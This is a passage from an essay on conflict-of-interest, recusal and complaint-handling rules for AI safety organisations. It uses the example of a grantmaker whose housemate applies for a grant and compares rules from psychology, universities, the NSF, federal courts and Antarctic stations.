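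### A grantmaker whose housemate applies

Suppose Maya makes grants for an AI safety foundation and shares a house in Berkeley with four other people. One of them, Tom, applies to the foundation for $150,000 to run a research project. Maya and Tom are good friends, but they aren't related and have never dated. The table shows what the rules in each of the five settings would require of Maya if they covered her.

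| Setting | What Maya would have to do | Who would decide or check |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | Stay out, if living with Tom could reasonably be expected to impair her judgement | Maya at first, then an ethics committee or licensing board after a complaint |
| University | Nothing, under rules that cover only couples and relatives | Nobody, unless she and Tom became a couple |
| NSF staff | Tell an ethics official and stay out unless authorised to take part | The ethics official, with another programme officer handling the application |
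| Federal court | Withdraw, if a reasonable person would question her impartiality | Maya at first, then a higher court |
| Antarctic station | Nothing about the application, but she couldn't harass Tom or punish him for a complaint | Her employer, with the NSF and its inspector general above it |

The government's ethics rules deal with the case most directly because they mention members of a household. The psychologists' standard and the law on judges would probably lead to the same result, but Maya would have to recognise the problem herself. Even if she believed she could be fair to Tom, a reasonable outsider would wonder whether she could reject a proposal from someone she lives with.

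The university rules don't cover the conflict because, like Apart Research's policy, they leave out friends and housemates. An AI safety organisation that adopted these rules would have to add both.

Judges with a conflict of interest can sometimes stay on a case if everyone involved agrees. That wouldn't work for Maya's foundation, because the people who need protection are the rival applicants. There may be 80 of them, and the foundation could hardly tell them all who Maya lives with and ask for their consent.

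The foundation also has to choose a replacement. Under the psychologists' code, people who delegate work should avoid giving it to anyone whose own multiple relationship with the client would probably lead to exploitation or a loss of objectivity. Another of Tom's housemates would therefore be a poor choice, and the Swedish evidence suggests that Maya's closest colleague might be, too. Suppose the foundation pays an academic in another city $150 an hour to review the proposal for ten hours, at a total cost of $1,500, or 1% of the grant. If the academic's score decides the matter, Tom gets a fair assessment and Maya doesn't have to defend the result at home.

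Maya could still leak information, because she knows what the foundation likes to fund and might help Tom with his draft, as any friend would. A recusal should therefore begin when she learns that he plans to apply, and cover advice as well as the final decision. A staff member who doesn't live with Tom could give him the same help that other applicants receive.

The case becomes harder if Maya's name is on the lease and Tom rents his room from her. If the foundation rejects him, he may struggle to pay her, so she has a financial interest as well as a friendship. A judge with a financial interest in a party would have to withdraw automatically. Maya's foundation should apply the same rule to her, without trying to judge whether $1,700 a month is enough to influence her.

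### Rules that AI safety organisations can copy

Restrictions that come with a job are the easiest for the AI safety scene to adopt. A funder can leave its staff free to live with whomever they like and still bar them from deciding on applications from partners, relatives, housemates and close friends. The best rules combine a list of specific ties with a general test, as the NSF and the federal courts do. The list applies even to people who don't think they are biased, and the general test covers ties that nobody thought to list. Questions about recent co-authors and job offers would suit AI safety evaluators as well as funders.

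Using outside decision-makers would also work well in the AI safety scene, but only if they have real authority. Small organisations could agree to decide one another's difficult cases, provided that they come from different social circles. This would help little if, for example, the directors of two charities shared a house.

People also need somewhere to complain outside the group they are complaining about. Twenty small organisations could share an independent investigator. If the service cost $120,000 a year, each would pay $6,000, much less than hiring one alone. The organisations would have to agree in advance on deadlines, what the investigator may tell each side, and how to protect complainants from retaliation. The Antarctic contractors lacked such common standards, and their staff had little confidence in investigations.

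The shared investigator could ask witnesses to speak but couldn't force them to, whereas a court can order people to produce documents and testify under oath, and the losing party can appeal. Private investigators can reach firm conclusions when both sides cooperate or there is a written record, as in the complaint inside the Centre for Effective Altruism. When two people give conflicting accounts of what happened in a bedroom, an investigator may never be able to establish who is right.

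AI safety also has no equivalent of a psychologist's licence. Someone dismissed by one nonprofit can join another, work for an AI company or start an organisation with a friend's money. A licensing board might prevent this, but it would have to decide who counts as a safety researcher, and in such a small field its members would probably come from the same circle as the people they judged. They might also find it convenient to treat an unpopular researcher as an unethical one. Voluntary rules for particular jobs would serve the scene better than a body that could shut people out of the field.

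The NSF can keep people out of Antarctica because it controls the stations, and the Diamond Dealers Club in New York could make its members accept arbitration because they needed access to its trade. No organisation controls who may live in Berkeley, attend a party there or work on AI safety.

Large funders have the nearest equivalent, because they could refuse to support organisations that lack a conflict policy and an outside complaints channel. The consultants who ran the 2024 Antarctic survey similarly recommended that the NSF make efforts to prevent harassment a condition of research awards. This requirement would quickly cover many small nonprofits, though not AI companies or private houses. It would also give more power to the people grantees are already most afraid to criticise, so complaints about the funder's own staff would have to go to an investigator whose contract the funder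 couldn't cancel early.
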